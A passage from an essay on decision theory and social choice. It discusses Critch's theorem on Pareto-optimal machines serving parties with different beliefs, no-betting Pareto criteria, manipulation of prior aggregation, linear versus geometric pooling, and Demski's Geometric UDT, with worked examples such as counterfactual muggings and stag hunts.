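The proof assumes that the machine can choose randomly between policies at the start and then stick to its choice. The value of a random choice to each party is the average of the policies' values to that party, weighted by their probabilities. We can plot each policy as a point, with its value to A on the horizontal axis and its value to B on the vertical axis. Because the machine can mix policies, every point on the line segment between two policies is also an available policy, so the points form a convex region.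 A Pareto-optimal policy lies on the upper right edge of this region, and we can draw a straight line through it with no part of the region beyond the line. For some pair of weights, all points on this line have the same weighted sum of values, and no policy has a higher sum. Conversely, a policy that was better for both parties would have a higher weighted sum, so a policy with the highest sum must be Pareto-optimal.

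The proof uses only the parties' initial expectations of whole policies, so it suits updateless agents, who judge policies solely by such expectations.

### How the weights shift

The second part of the theorem describes what a Pareto-optimal machine does after it has observed something. A's expected utility is a sum over all the sequences of observations the machine might receive, each multiplied by the probability A gives it. The same is true of B's. The machine can therefore maximise the total by maximising the part that belongs to each sequence. After a sequence h, it chooses the action a that maximises

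w_A × P_A(h) × E_A(U_A | h, a) + w_B × P_B(h) × E_B(U_B | h, a)

where P_A(h) and P_B(h) are the probabilities the two parties gave to those observations, given the machine's earlier actions. Critch works backwards from the last step, so that each choice takes the later ones into account.

The effective weights are now w_A × P_A(h) and w_B × P_B(h), so the party that predicted the observations better gets more say. Suppose the parties start with equal weights, and A gives each observation a probability of 0.8 while B gives it 0.2:

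| Observations so far | A's weight × probability | B's weight × probability | Shares of the total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 to 1 |
| **1** | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 4 to 1 |
| **2** | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.94 and 0.06 | 16 to 1 |

After ten such observations, the ratio is over a million to one. If the parties have the same beliefs, they always give the observations the same probability, so the weights never change and Harsanyi's formula follows as a special case.

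In the cake example, equal weights become 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B when the robot sees red. A's weight is above the threshold of 2/3, so A gets the whole cake. If each owner had been only 60% sure of its colour, A's weight would have risen to 0.6 and the robot would have split the cake. Both owners would have preferred the split too, since the bet would have been worth only 0.6 × 30 = 18 to each.

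The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule. The machine acts as if someone had secretly tossed a weighted coin at the start to decide whether A or B was right, both about how the world works and about which goals to pursue. Evidence that A is right about the world then also counts as evidence for A's goals. Neither party believes in this coin, but acting as if it existed makes the machine value the same outcome differently in different states of the world. The earlier impossibility results assume that the chooser doesn't do this, so they don't apply to the machine.

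### Betting with influence

A Pareto-optimal policy can also be seen as a bet. In Critch's example, Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse will appear tomorrow, and Bob is 80% sure that they won't. Both expect to gain from a deal in which the machine gives more weight to Alice's preferences if the Horsemen appear and to Bob's if they don't. The machine's policy is not yet Pareto-optimal if it could still settle another bet that both parties want.

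Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple machine of this kind and tested it on a simulated frozen lake. One party wanted the machine to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeeded. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move had a 20% chance of going wrong. In a run where every move succeeded, the machine first headed for goal 2. Each success multiplied the first party's relative weight by 1/0.8 = 1.25. After eight successes in a row, that weight had grown about sixfold, and the machine turned towards goal 1.

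In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed. The first party had thought failure impossible, so its weight fell to zero and could never recover. Any party that is certain of something loses all its influence in this way if it is wrong.

### A side payment in the two-player mugging

In the two-player mugging, a joint policy of paying $100 each on heads to win $1,000 each on tails is worth $450 to A, whose prior on tails is 0.5, and −$45 to B, whose prior is 0.05. Suppose A also gives B $60 on heads:

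| | Result on heads | Result on tails | Value by the agent's own prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | −$160 | $1,000 | 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $160 = $420 |
| **B** | −$40 | $1,000 | 0.05 × $1,000 − 0.95 × $40 = $12 |

Both now prefer paying to refusing, and neither has changed its mind about the coin. Any payment between about $47 and $900 would do.

This deal is still not Pareto-optimal if the agents can also transfer money on tails. A dollar on tails is worth 50 cents to A but only 5 cents to B, while a dollar on heads is worth 50 cents to A and 95 cents to B. Suppose B gives A its $1,000 prize on tails, and A raises its payment to B on heads to $120. A then gains $2,000 on tails and loses $220 on heads, so the deal is worth 0.5 × $2,000 − 0.5 × $220 = $890 to A. B gains $20 on heads and nothing on tails, so the deal is worth 0.95 × $20 = $19 to B. Both agents prefer this deal to the first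 one.

The agents have to find such deals by comparing whole policies. The step-by-step rule would fail here because the branches are linked, and a machine that followed it would refuse to pay once the coin had landed heads. Critch notes that the model assumes a clear boundary between the machine and its environment, which is unsuitable if others can copy or simulate the machine. The first part of the theorem still holds as long as the predictor treats a randomly chosen policy the same way it would treat that policy on its own.

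### Agreement for opposite reasons

If A and B like a deal only because they disagree, their agreement may not be a reason to favour it. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) argues that agreement carries no weight when people's reasons for it conflict. Mongin imagines a plan to build a bridge from a poor, traditional country to a richer neighbour. One group expects an influx of goods and people to end the old way of life, and would welcome that. The other group loves the old way of life and expects the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Both groups want the bridge, but one of them will be disappointed whichever forecast is right.

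Mongin calls this spurious unanimity. It arises when differences in beliefs and differences in goals offset each other, and it is very common. Suppose two people assign different probabilities to events and rank two outcomes in opposite ways. Under the standard axioms of expected utility, they then agree on infinitely many choices for opposite reasons. Mongin argues that an outside observer needs a reason to endorse what people agree on, and that the only reasons available are theirs. If those reasons are opposed, the observer has no basis for endorsing the choice.

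The cake example shows that such agreements can be wasteful. Splitting the cake gives the owners 20 each, or 40 in total. The bet gives 30 to one and nothing to the other. Both owners vote for the bet even though it gives them 10 less in total, whatever the true probability of red.

Critch largely accepts this. In a 2020 interview with Daniel Filan, he said that the theorem is not a recommendation and that he expects bad outcomes from applying it mechanically. He described a trade-off between cooperation and fairness. Letting people bet on their beliefs makes a joint project attractive to everyone at the start, so they are less likely to walk away and fight over the technology. But those with false beliefs then lose influence at every step, perhaps forever. He would like the parties to share information first, so that they start on more equal terms.

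Mongin is writing about an observer who judges what is best for society, and he separates this from the democratic principle that a people's unanimous decisions are legitimate. He thinks spurious unanimity creates a difficulty for the democratic principle but doesn't overturn it. Two agents who negotiate for themselves are more like citizens making a decision than like the observer. If each has thought carefully about its prior, the objection from spurious unanimity gives outsiders a reason not to endorse the deal, but it doesn't give either agent a reason to reject it.

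### Separating bets from other deals

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) proposes a test meant to rule out pure bets without ruling out every deal between people who disagree. A change passes if everyone it affects prefers it under their own beliefs, and if there is a single belief, which nobody has to hold, under which they would all still prefer it.

Two of their examples show the difference. Ann thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, Bill thinks the chance is 1/3, and they bet a dollar on it. No single probability would make both expect to win. In the other example, Agnes is 90% sure that her start-up will succeed and earn $10 million, but she won't risk the $1 million it needs. Barry, an investor, puts the chance at only 30% but will provide the money in return for half the profit. Although they disagree widely,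 the deal would make sense to both if they shared either Agnes's belief or Barry's.

The same test separates the two deals in the mugging:

| Change | First party gains if the probability is | Second party gains if it is | Shared beliefs that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann and Bill's bet (oil above $100)** | Above 50% | Below 50% | None |
| **Barry funds Agnes (success)** | Above 0% | Above 16.7% | Above 16.7% |
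| **Cake bet instead of a split (red)** | Above 66.7% | Below 33.3% | None |
| **$60 deal instead of refusing (tails)** | Above 13.8% | Above 3.8% | Above 13.8% |
| **$120 deal instead of $60 deal (tails)** | Above 5.7% | Below 5.7% | None |

The $60 deal passes because it lets the agents win a prize from the predictor that neither could win alone. Moving from the $60 deal to the $120 deal only shifts money between them, so that move is a bet. But if the agents had gone straight from refusing to the $120 deal, it would have passed, because both would gain from it at any probability of tails between 9.9% and 100%. Whether a deal passes can therefore depend on what the agents compare it with.

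Gilboa and colleagues also prove that an outsider can apply the second condition without knowing anyone's beliefs. A suitable shared belief exists exactly when, for every way of weighting the people affected, their weighted total utility rises in at least one state of the world. In the oil bet, Ann and Bill have $2 between them in both states, with or without the bet, so with equal weights the total never rises and the bet fails the condition.

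### Is the test too weak or too strict?

The test blocks few deals, and some of those it allows look dubious. Dietrich describes two gentlemen who are considering a duel, each 85% sure that he would win. Both value winning at 1. The first values losing at −5, so he expects 0.1. The second doesn't mind dying and values losing at 0, so he expects 0.85. They can't both be right about their chances, but the duel passes the test because some shared beliefs would also make both expect to gain. For example, if both thought the first gentleman had a 90% chance of winning, he would expect 0.4 and his opponent 0.1. If the second gentleman had also valued losing at −5, the test would have blocked the duel, because no shared belief would have made both expect to gain.

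In *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014) propose a stricter test, in which everyone must gain according to each person's beliefs. The duel fails because the second gentleman's beliefs imply a heavy expected loss for the first. The start-up passes. The $60 deal fails because, by B's prior, it costs A $102. To pass, B would have to think the deal is good for A too, which seems too much to ask of self-interested agents with different priors.

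Gilboa and colleagues' test passes any bet if we add to the model a state in which the deal brings eternal bliss to all. Even if every agent dismisses that state, a belief that makes it likely justifies the deal. Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong avoid this problem in their own criterion by considering only the agents' beliefs and averages of them. Gilboa and colleagues admit that their test needs a carefully chosen list of states, but they defend considering other beliefs on the grounds that if some of the agents must be wrong, all of them might be. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, later argued that the test may be too narrow for agents who don't reduce their uncertainty to a single probability distribution. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, find that spurious unanimity can arise among such agents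 even when they all have the same set of priors.

The objection to betting is weaker once the coin has landed, because an updateless agent's prior then resembles a taste more than a belief. Gilboa and colleagues compare the oil bet with a mathematically identical trade in which Alice, who prefers apples, swaps fruit with Bob, who prefers bananas. They object only to the bet, because beliefs, unlike tastes, can be mistaken, and they accept that their analysis would be useless if probabilities were merely part of a mathematical description of preferences. The objection therefore applies to a deal that A and B make before the toss, but keeping the deal after the coin has landed heads looks more like swapping fruit.

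### When two agents must carry out the deal

Critch's theorem concerns a single machine whose owners' current beliefs are common knowledge, so neither owner can learn anything from the other's willingness to sign. Critch adds in a footnote that a lasting disagreement the machine can't resolve would also be enough.

In an example of Mongin's, two people each draw a ball, unseen by the other, from an urn in which 10% of the balls are white, and put it back. Someone who draws a white ball thinks there is a 90% chance that it is the only white one drawn. If both draw white, both would happily bet an outsider that only one white ball was drawn, and both would lose. They have the same prior and agree completely, but each lacks the other's evidence. If they told each other their probabilities, they would both realise that both balls were white and decline the bet.

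Agents may also have a reason to lie about their priors. B's real prior is 0.05, so it needs at least $47 to join the policy of paying. If B convinced A that its prior was 0.01, it could claim to need $90. Critch lists honest reporting among the problems that the theorem leaves unsolved.

Two separate agents must also each do their part. If A promised B the $60 unconditionally, B would do best to take the money and refuse to pay the predictor, because it would then expect 0.95 × $60 = $57 instead of $12. So A should pay B and the predictor only if B pays the predictor. The agents could arrange this if they could read each other's programs or had an enforceable contract.

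Desai and colleagues warn that a party whose prospects suddenly worsen may want to end the cooperation. They estimated how the losing party in their experiment would have judged its prospects as the machine crossed the lake. In the world where moves always succeeded, that party's expectations stayed high until the machine turned towards the other goal, then fell sharply. In the mugging, two updating agents who had signed the $60 deal would both want to cancel it on seeing heads, because A would be about to lose $160 and B $40 for nothing in return.

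Updateless agents would keep the deal after the coin has landed, because judged by their priors it is still worth $420 to A and $12 to B. They therefore need no court to enforce it. This is an advantage over updating agents, but each must be confident that the other is updateless too. It also depends on their priors not changing. An open-minded A that thought of trick coins and decided that its prior on tails should have been below 13.8% would want to withdraw.

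### A shared rule for scoring joint policies

A commenter on LessWrong has suggested that updateless agents should search through joint policies and score them by a shared social choice rule, which combines the preferences of several parties. Agents that agreed on how to resolve conflicts of interest could then settle on the same joint policy.

A and B could then run the same search, which they couldn't do while each scored the candidates by its own prior. A rule such as Critch's weighted sum takes both priors as inputs, so both agents calculate the same score for every candidate. Each agent can keep its own prior, but they have to know each other's priors and utilities and break ties the same way.

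The agents also have to agree on the rule. With equal weights on each agent's dollars and no side payments, paying scores $450 − $45 = $405 and refusing scores nothing, so under the rule B would accept a deal it expects to lose money on. Critch notes that a Pareto-optimal policy may give a party less than it could get without an agreement. B has no reason to adopt such a rule unless it expects to gain from it on other occasions.

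Rules that protect both agents can still conflict. Suppose A and B consider only payments on heads. A rule that equalizes their expected gains sets the payment at $341, which gives each an expected gain of about $279. The Nash bargaining solution sets it at $474, which gives A an expected gain of $213 and B one of $405. If A's policy is to offer at most $341 and B's is to accept no less than $474, they both refuse the predictor, although each would have preferred either payment to no deal.

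## Can agents negotiate a single prior?

A and B could agree on one prior and each follow the policy that looks best under it, instead of scoring every joint policy with two priors. One agreement might work for many games, though they would still need a rule for dividing the gains when their goals conflict.

### What it means to bargain over a belief

Clifton would like AI developers to agree on priors for the most dangerous encounters, but he admits that the idea sounds odd. People normally change their beliefs because of evidence, and an offer from someone else isn't evidence about a coin. He answers that an agent with limited computing power may find many priors reasonable, especially if its "beliefs" are some complicated property of a neural network. An agent with no firm reason to prefer 0.3 to 0.4 loses little by using its partner's figure, and it could lose a great deal if the two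 figures don't match.

This doesn't help an agent that has a definite prior and thinks its partner's is wrong. The critic in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* argues that an agent has "no choice but to trust its own prior", and cites work by the philosopher Ben Levinstein. If an agent rates possible beliefs by how well it expects decisions based on them to turn out, its own beliefs get the highest rating. Demski replies that this is true only if the agent can write down the alternatives in full. Alice can think that Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers without knowing what they are, perhaps because he has more information. That gives Alice a reason to learn from Bob, but no reason to compromise with him once she knows exactly what he believes and why.

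The agents only have to act on the shared prior and can keep their own beliefs. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, distinguish a consensus, where everyone adopts the group's probabilities, from a compromise, where they keep their own opinions and use the group's only when acting for the group. An agent can accept a compromise if it expects, under its own prior, to do better by accepting, for example because its partner will then do the same.

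In the two-player mugging, suppose A's prior on tails is 0.5 and B's is 0.1. Doubts about each other could lead both to refuse. If they both act on the average of their priors, 0.3, they both pay, and by their own priors A expects to gain $450 and B $10. But if B's prior is 0.05, the average is 0.275, so they still pay, and B expects to lose $45. Without compensation, B would accept only a shared prior below 1/11, at which neither agent would pay. Bargaining over the prior is therefore an indirect way of bargaining over the policy.

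A single prior also leaves out some good deals, because it gives A and B no reason to bet with each other, even though each would expect to gain from a bet under its own original prior. The shifting weights in Critch's theorem let them capture such gains.

### Averaging what the agents report

The simplest method is for both agents to report their priors and use the average. Clifton warns that agents may misreport. For instance, the target of a threat would want to understate how credible it finds the threat.

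Agents can have a reason to lie even when they want the same thing. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi, 2024) analyses a group that invests according to its members' average reported belief. Suppose A and B jointly own $100 and must divide it between heads and tails before a coin toss. They keep only the part they placed on the side that comes up. Each wants to maximise the expected logarithm of what they keep, so each would like the share placed on tails to equal its own probability of tails. The share the group actually places on tails is the average of the probabilities A and B report.

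Let A's real prior on tails be 0.5 and B's 0.05, and let them take turns adjusting their reports:

| | A's report | B's report | Share placed on tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both honest** | 0.5 | 0.05 | 27.5% |
| **A adjusts** | 0.95 | 0.05 | 50% |
| **B adjusts** | 0.95 | 0 | 47.5% |
| **A adjusts again** | 1 | 0 | 50% |

B would now like to report a negative number but can't, so the process stops at exactly the division A wanted. By A's prior, this division is as good as having $50 for certain, up from $44.65 for the honest division. By B's prior, the value has fallen from $69.07 to $50.

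Chambers and colleagues prove that with two agents and two states, the average ends up at the median of 1/2 and the agents' two real beliefs. So if one agent's prior is below 1/2 and the other's is above it, the average is 1/2, however far apart the priors are. An observer who saw only the reports would think the agents disagreed far more than they do. With more states, the equilibrium reports match how people with those beliefs would spread their bets at a racetrack where the amounts bet determine the odds.

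The agents in this model know each other's beliefs, but the planner who averages their reports doesn't. Two agents that can read each other's programs could check the reports instead of trusting them. However, a developer who foresaw the negotiation might then build an agent with an exaggerated prior.

### Could another rule keep them honest?

Dietrich and List (2023), in *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation*, show that this problem extends beyond averaging. They call a rule manipulable if a member can ever move the group's probability for a proposition towards their own by misreporting their beliefs. When the group must assign probabilities to more than a single proposition and its negation, every rule is manipulable unless it always adopts the same member's probabilities or sometimes overrides a belief that everyone shares.

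For a single proposition, using the median gives the agents no reason to lie. Two agents can add a fixed third value, such as 1/2, and use the middle one of the three. If A's prior is 0.5 and B's is 0.05, the result is 0.5. B can't lower it by reporting less than 0.05, and A doesn't want to change it because it is A's own prior. The agents also reached 0.5 under the averaging rule, but only by lying about their beliefs.

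The median fails for richer questions because the medians may not total 1. Suppose there are three possible states. A gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, B gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and the fixed values are 1/3 each. The medians are 1/3, 1/3 and 0.1, which total about 0.77. If the agents scale them up to total 1, each state's probability depends on the reports about the others, so the agents can manipulate the result again. Dietrich and List describe a partial solution, in which the agents take medians only for a few basic questions that everyone agrees to treat as independent, and calculate everything else from those. The agents can still manipulate the calculated answers, but not the basic ones.

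Dietrich and List also observe that an opportunity to manipulate may go unused. A person has to know enough about the others' opinions, work out which lie would help, and be willing to tell it. These requirements offer some protection in a committee of people, but much less among agents that calculate the best policy and follow it.

### Letting shared evidence choose the prior

Clifton's own proposal asks for no reports. The developers agree in advance on a loss function L, which measures how badly a probability fits a set of data. When their agents meet, both use

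p(H) = argminₚ L(p, H)

that is, the probability p that best fits H, the data both have observed. The developers don't have to agree on anything else about how their agents learn.

For a coin that has landed tails k times in n tosses, a standard choice is the logarithmic loss, −k ln p − (n − k) ln(1 − p), which is smallest at p = k/n. Suppose A starts as if it had seen one head and one tail, and B as if it had seen nineteen heads and one tail. They watch 20 tosses together, and two land tails. A's probability of tails on the next toss is now 3/22, or about 0.136, and B's is 3/40, or 0.075. The best-fitting probability is 0.1, just above the break-even point of 1/11, so both agents pay in the two-player mugging. B expects this to lose $17.50, but would have expected it to lose $45 before seeing any tosses.

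Neither agent can gain by lying, but the developers could still disagree about the loss function. If the loss is the total squared error, the best fit is again 0.1. If it is the total absolute error, the best fit is 0 because most tosses landed heads, so both agents refuse. A loss function also doesn't help much when there are few observations. With no tosses, every probability fits equally well, and after a single toss that lands tails, the best-fitting probability of tails is 1. The developers could add a penalty for extreme values, but choosing the penalty is much like choosing a prior. Clifton's main concern is private information, such as whether a threatener can bind itself, and the agents may learn little about that from shared observations.

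Updateless agents would also have to agree on a cutoff for the data they fit the prior to. If H includes the toss that the predictor's offer depends on, and that toss landed heads, then the best-fitting probability that it landed tails is zero, so neither agent pays. To keep the benefits of being updateless, the agents must fit the prior only to evidence from before the branches separate.

### Linear or geometric pooling?

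Suppose the agents report honestly. They still have to choose a formula. Linear pooling takes a weighted average of their probabilities. Geometric pooling multiplies them together, each raised to a power that serves as its weight, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. With equal weights and two states, the pooled probability is

√(p_A p_B) / (√(p_A p_B) + √((1 − p_A)(1 − p_B)))

Dietrich and List report the classic argument for linear pooling. If there are more than two possible states, linear pooling is the only method that preserves unanimous opinions and makes the group's probability for each event depend only on the members' probabilities for that event. The group's probability for an event therefore doesn't depend on how finely the agents divide up the possibilities.

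Geometric pooling fits better with learning. Suppose A and B, with priors on tails of 0.5 and 0.05, receive a tip that is twice as likely if the coin is going to land tails:

| | A | B | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the tip** | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.275 | 0.187 |
| **Each updates, then they pool** | 0.667 | 0.095 | 0.381 | 0.315 |
| **They pool, then update the pool** | | | 0.431 | 0.315 |

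With linear pooling, the answer depends on whether they pool before or after the tip. Dietrich proves that, with three or more states, only rules that combine utilities linearly and probabilities geometrically let a group update consistently, respond smoothly to its members' opinions, and respect their shared preferences when their beliefs agree.

But the geometric pool depends on how the agents divide up the possibilities. If they split heads into "heads by luck" and "heads because the coin is weighted", A might give these 40% and 10%, and B might give them 9.5% and 85.5%. Neither agent has changed its probability of tails, yet the pooled probability of tails rises from 18.7% to 24.5%. Any agent can also veto a state by assigning it zero probability, because its pooled probability is then zero too.

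Baccelli and Stewart's *Support for geometric pooling* argues for the method by assuming that the people pooling their opinions have a common prior. Agents who negotiate because they lack one can't use that argument.

Agents that pool their priors with different formulas can still disagree about what to do. If the prize in the mugging were $300 instead of $1,000, paying would break even at a prior of 25% on tails. An agent that pooled linearly would get 27.5% and pay, while one that pooled geometrically would get 18.7% and refuse.

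### Why beliefs and values don't separate cleanly

*The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) shows a limit to settling beliefs in one negotiation and values in another. It studies procedures where the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and the group's values only on its members' values. If such a procedure keeps any belief that everyone shares and guarantees a Pareto-optimal choice, the group's beliefs must always be those of one fixed member.

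Two side-payment deals in the mugging show where the conflict comes from. In the first, A pays B $60 on heads. In the second, A pays B $120 on heads and B gives A its $1,000 prize on tails. Both agents prefer the second deal by their own priors. But under either deal the pair gains a total of $2,000 on tails and loses $200 on heads, so a chooser that used a single prior and valued each agent's dollars equally would be indifferent between them, whatever the prior. Unequal weights would make things worse, because the chooser would want to move all the money to the agent it favoured.

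Mongin's *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1993) finds that under the weaker versions of the Pareto principle, only some form of dictatorship is possible when members' beliefs or values are sufficiently varied. The strong version requires the group to prefer an option if some members prefer it and the rest are indifferent. As Mongin later summarised the result, no procedure can then succeed unless the members have identical probabilities or identical utilities.

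Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler avoid this problem by requiring the group to follow a shared preference only when the choice depends on events whose probabilities everyone agrees on. The group must then average both its members' utilities and their beliefs, so this result favours linear pooling, whereas Dietrich's favours geometric pooling. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) criticises even this weaker requirement, pointing out that people may agree on a probability only because they have different private information.

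These theorems imply that if two agents negotiating on their own behalf adopt a single prior, they pass up some deals that both would prefer. They may accept that to avoid working out a separate deal for every game, but neither has a reason to accept a pooled prior that leaves it worse off than having no agreement.

### Bargaining between the hypotheses of one agent

Demski has proposed a way of choosing a prior that takes account of what each party would get without an agreement. The parties are the hypotheses within a single agent's prior. In a first sketch, in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a predictor makes its $100 request five times on the strength of one coin toss, and the agent has $500. Instead of adding up expected dollars, the agent maximises the product of its final wealth in the two branches:

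| Times the agent pays | Wealth in the winning branch | Wealth in the paying branch | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| **1** | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| **2** | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| **3** | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| **4** | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| **5** | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

This agent pays twice, because further payments would take too much from the branch where it pays. An ordinary updateless agent that valued every dollar equally would pay all five times.

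*Geometric UDT* (2025) turns the sketch into a definite rule. Divide the prior into hypotheses. Let π₀ be the fallback, the policy an updating agent would follow, and let E_h(π) be the expected utility of policy π if hypothesis h is true. The agent chooses the policy that maximises the product, over all hypotheses, of the gains

E_h(π) − E_h(π₀)

This is the Nash bargaining solution with hypotheses as the bargainers. The aim is for no hypothesis to do worse than it would have if the agent had updated.

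Demski's example is an AI that must learn what humans value. Its designers have narrowed the answer to puppies or rainbows and give each a probability of 1/2. The AI will find out which is right within seconds of starting up. Filling a world with puppies is worth 90 if puppies are right and 0 otherwise, while filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are right and 0 otherwise.

If each hypothesis cares only about the world in which it is true, the best policy is to make whatever humans turn out to value, which has an expected value of 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 100 = 95. In the second version, each hypothesis cares just as much about what the AI would have done in the other world. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors".

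| Policy | Value if puppies are right | Value if rainbows are right | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always puppies** | 180 | 0 | 90 |
| **Always rainbows** | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| **Whichever is right** | 90 | 100 | 95 |
| **Whichever is wrong** | 90 | 100 | 95 |

A plain updateless AI always makes rainbows, even after it has overwhelming evidence that humans value puppies. The slightly cheaper goal takes everything.

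Under Geometric UDT, the fallback is to make whichever is right, which is worth 90 to the puppy hypothesis and 100 to the rainbow hypothesis. Let f be the total amount of puppies across the two worlds, from 0 to 2. The puppy hypothesis gets 90f, and the rainbow hypothesis gets 100(2 − f), so the product of the gains is

(90f − 90) × (100(2 − f) − 100) = −9,000(f − 1)²

This is zero when f = 1 and negative otherwise. The fallback is already Pareto-optimal, so there are no gains from trade between the hypotheses, and the AI keeps the even split.

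An updateless agent could reach the same split from a different prior. Let q be the weight on puppies. Always making puppies is worth 180q, and always making rainbows is worth 200(1 − q). These are equal at q = 10/19, or about 53%, so every split between the two is equally good at that prior. Demski calls a prior that results from bargaining "fair", as opposed to the "honest" prior of 1/2. The agent is still updateless, but its weights depend partly on the payoff available under each hypothesis without a deal.

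### Objections to Geometric UDT

A commenter argued that the AI should just make rainbows. If it doesn't matter under either hypothesis which world the AI is in, there is no point in finding out, and rainbows take fewer resources. Demski agreed, provided that the even odds describe what people want. But if the odds describe uncertainty about true values that people haven't yet identified, Demski thinks people should want a guarantee that holds whatever those values are, and argued that Geometric UDT is better by any of the values that might be the true ones.

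That claim is too strong. If rainbows are right, always making rainbows is worth 200 and the even split only 100. The rule guarantees that the outcome is no worse under either hypothesis than it would be with an updating AI. People who fear a total loss may want that guarantee, but someone who maximises expected utility under the honest prior has no reason to accept lower expected utility to get it.

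Another commenter found a fault in the formula. If a policy makes two hypotheses worse off, both gains are negative, so their product is positive. In the example, an AI that made nothing would score (−90) × (−100) = 9,000 and beat every sensible policy. The rule therefore has to exclude any policy that leaves a hypothesis below its fallback.

Demski raises a more serious problem, which arises when two hypotheses are exactly opposed, so that whatever one gains the other loses. Any policy that harms neither must give both a gain of zero. Suppose that two other hypotheses could each gain 60 from a trade that doesn't affect the opposed pair. The product is 60 × 60 × 0 × 0 = 0, the same as for the fallback, so the rule no longer favours the trade. If every hypothesis has an exact opposite, which Demski expects to be common with machine learning, no policy improves on the fallback for every hypothesis.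 Demski suggests that a policy might need to satisfy only a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, but doesn't say how to choose one.

The result also depends on what counts as a hypothesis. If heads and tails are the bargainers in a single counterfactual mugging, the heads branch would lose $100 by paying and get nothing back, so it refuses. Demski noted this difficulty in the earlier post and hoped that the payment could be part of a larger bargain.

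### From hypotheses to hunters

Demski thinks the same method could handle uncertainty about which prior is correct, but *Geometric UDT* concerns the hypotheses of one agent, which calculates the bargain and carries it out itself. Applying the method to two separate agents is a further step, because they could lie about their probabilities or back out of the bargain.

The two hunters in the earlier stag hunt have different confidence in each other. Without an agreement, A would hunt stag and expect 3.7, while B would hunt hare and expect 3. These expected payoffs are their fallbacks. Mutual stag gives each hunter 4, so A gains 0.3, B gains 1, and the product of their gains is 0.3. Mutual hare would leave A 0.7 worse off by its own estimate. Mutual stag is the only joint policy that neither hunter thinks is worse than its fallback. If both hunters had doubted each other enough to hunt hare,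 mutual hare would also have been acceptable, since each would still get 3. The rule would still pick mutual stag, because each hunter would gain 1 from it and nothing from mutual hare.

The hunters can agree on what to do without agreeing on how alike they are, so their bargain doesn't give them a single prior. Each only has to be at least 75% sure that the other will keep the agreement. This is the original stag hunt again, with "keep the agreement" in place of "hunt stag".

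Now suppose they trust each other completely but disagree about whether there are any stags. A puts the chance at 95% and B at 70%. If they hunt stag together, each gets 4 if there are stags and nothing if there aren't. The average of their priors, 82.5%, is above the 75% needed, so a pooled prior would have them both hunt stag. B would expect 2.8, less than the 3 it could get from hunting hare. If they bargain instead, with hare as the fallback, B will refuse to hunt stag unless A offers it part of A's catch. This protects B from a bad deal, but it also lets a cautious partner block a hunt that would have gone well.

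When interests conflict, overconfident agents may see no gain in bargaining, like the two drivers in Chicken who refused a coin toss and then crashed.

### Agreeing on how to agree

Before A and B can bargain over a prior, they need to agree on a bargaining rule, since the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can conflict, and on a fallback, since each will want one that favours it. They also need a shared list of possibilities, because the geometric pool changed when the agents merely divided heads into two kinds. The open-minded agents that Macé and colleagues describe revise their priors when they think of a new possibility, which could reopen a bargain that both had accepted.

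Agents could negotiate these things too, but that negotiation would need its own rule and fallback, and so on. An updateless agent also judges each of these negotiations by its original prior. Clifton suggests that whether an agent decides to use a procedure for making priors common might depend on its higher-order priors (its beliefs about what its partner believes), but leaves a principled answer to future work.

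The regress stops if both original priors favour the same procedure. Suppose A and B expect to meet many two-player muggings with different coins. For some coins, A's prior on tails is 0.5 and B's is 0.05, and for others it is the reverse. They consider a rule of always acting on the average, 0.275, which means that they always pay. By its own prior, each agent gains $450 on the coins it is hopeful about and loses $45 on the others. If s is the share of hopeful coins an agent expects, joining is worthwhile when

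450s − 45(1 − s) > 0

which requires s to be above 1/11. An agent that expects half the coins to be hopeful values the rule at $202.50 a game, while one that expects only 5% of them to be hopeful values it at −$20.25 and refuses to join. The agents don't have to agree on s, as long as each agent's own estimate is above 1/11.
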